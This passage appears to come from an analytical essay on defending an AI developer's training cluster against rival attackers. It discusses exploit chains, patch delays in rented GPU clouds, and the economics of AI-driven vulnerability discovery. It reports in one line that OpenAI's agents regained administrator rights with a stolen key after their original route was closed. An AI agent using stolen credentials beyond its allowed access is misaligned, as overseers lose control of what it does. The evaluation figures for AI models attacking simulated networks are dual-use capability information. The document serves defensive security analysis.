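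The attacker doesn't need all the flaws to be unpatched on the same day. Someone who gets into the package mirror in March can stay there undetected and use a kernel flaw in June. OpenAI's agents regained administrator rights with a stolen key after the original route had closed. Multiplying the probabilities that each flaw is unpatched on a given day therefore underestimates the risk, unless the operator also finds and removes intruders before the next flaw appears.

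Some evidence on how well AI manages such a sequence comes from one of AISI's simulated networks, which has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The simulation starts with the attacker already inside the network, nobody defends it, there is no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a path that works. A real training cluster should be much harder to attack, though the OpenAI case suggests that alarms only help if people act on them.

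Isolation also protects better against theft than against sabotage. A thief has to get the model's weights out, and they are a very large file, so the leader can watch the few connections through which they might leave. A saboteur only needs to get malicious code in, and a package that an engineer installs from the mirror could do damage without contacting its author.

A rival may not use software flaws at all. Pesoli and colleagues argue that attackers choose whichever reliable method takes the fewest resources, which is often a stolen password, a bribed insider or a deceived employee. They cite Verizon's 2025 report, in which 20% of breaches began with a software flaw and 22% with stolen credentials. In cases investigated by the security company Mandiant, the figures were 33% and 16%. Both companies mostly see ordinary intrusions, and the paper notes that the best zero-days are used by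 attackers and against targets that seldom appear in such data. Still, even if the leader fixed every known flaw immediately, its other weaknesses would remain.

### What the leader gains by looking first

Murphy and Stone are pessimistic about most companies. They use "trailing-edge organizations" to mean companies that spend little on security and patch late, not trailing attackers. In their view, these companies have survived because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. AI makes attacks cheaper and removes the shortage of attackers, while the companies are as slow as ever. In a British government survey, only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Murphy and Stone argue that catching up with today's best defenders will not be enough, because attacks will come sooner after each disclosure.

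A leading AI developer doesn't fit this description very well. States would try to break into its cluster whatever the attacks cost, so the first half of the argument adds little. But the developer may rent its cluster from a company that does fit, and the auditors who tested 25 GPU clouds found that most updated on a fixed cycle of a month or longer. Murphy and Stone warn that even a careful company inherits its suppliers' delays. After Heartbleed was disclosed, users of web servers and browsers could fix it quickly. Users of firewalls and industrial control systems with the same flawed library had to wait weeks for the maker to rebuild and test its firmware, and they never got a fix if the maker had gone out of business.

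For organisations at the leading edge, they write that the net effect of AI on attack and defence is "not yet clear". The best case for the leader starts from an idea they take from a 2019 paper by Garfinkel and Dafoe. An attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed. When both sides search only a little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching helps the attacker. But a program has a limited number of flaws, so when both sides search very thoroughly, the defender finds nearly everything the attacker can find, and the advantage moves to the defender. A leader with the strongest AI and a great deal of computing power could reach that point before anyone else.

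Finding flaws first protects the leader only in software that stays the same, and only against the flaws it fixes. Murphy and Stone note that new features, vendor updates and even security fixes introduce new flaws. If the leader has a large backlog of repairs, a rival can still use the unfixed flaws, even if the leader has found nearly every flaw.

Pesoli and colleagues give a more practical reason for optimism. Finding suspected flaws has become cheap. Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on a thousand runs of Mythos Preview over one program and got several dozen findings, which is at most about $830 each if there were at least 24. As in Project Glasswing, the bottleneck is checking and fixing the flaws. When Claude Opus 4.6 searched Firefox, Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, and Mozilla accepted 22 of them as security flaws. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that checking this many reports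 would cost between $5,600 and $56,000 in experts' time. That much work would overwhelm a volunteer project, but a leading developer could easily afford it. Even the higher figure is about 3% of the $1.8 million that the six-hour stop costs in the earlier example.

As the owner of the code, the leader also has the build system, the tests, knowledge of how the software runs in practice and the authority to release a change. It can fix a flaw without proving that anyone could use it, while the attacker needs a flaw that it can exploit reliably on the real target and combine with others. In the Firefox work, several hundred attempts to build attacks cost about $4,000 and produced two crude ones, which worked only because the testers had switched off some of the browser's protections.

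Looking first also compares well with not looking. In the driver example, the leader's report leads to a published fix and a 32-day window. If the leader had never looked and the flaw had stayed in the driver for another three years, the chance of someone else finding it in that time would be about 16% at RAND's rate, and the expected exposure would be about 90 days. At ten times that rate, the expected exposure would be more than a year and a half. These numbers are rough, because the finder might be an honest researcher who reports the flaw, and because a published fix informs every attacker at once. But the leader would have to be very confident that the rival's AI is poor at finding flaws to consider silence the safer choice.

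The leader can do better than either if it can block the flaw on its own servers before it tells the vendor. R then ends on day 1, and the fix's release date no longer matters to the leader. Together AI blocked Copy Fail on its servers within hours, though only after the flaw was public. This works for features that a cluster can do without, for the leader's own code, and for open-source software that the leader is willing to patch itself.

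A rival could exploit a known flaw in the firmware of a network card that every training job needs. In the hypothetical case from the rented clouds, the card may not get its fix until day 120. If the chip maker publishes on day 60, the rival understands the flaw on day 62 and can attack from day 67, which leaves 53 days before the fix. The leader's AI may have found the flaw months before the rival's would have, but the leader can do little with that lead except keep untrusted programs away from the card and press the chip maker, the server maker and the cloud company to test the fix before it becomes public.
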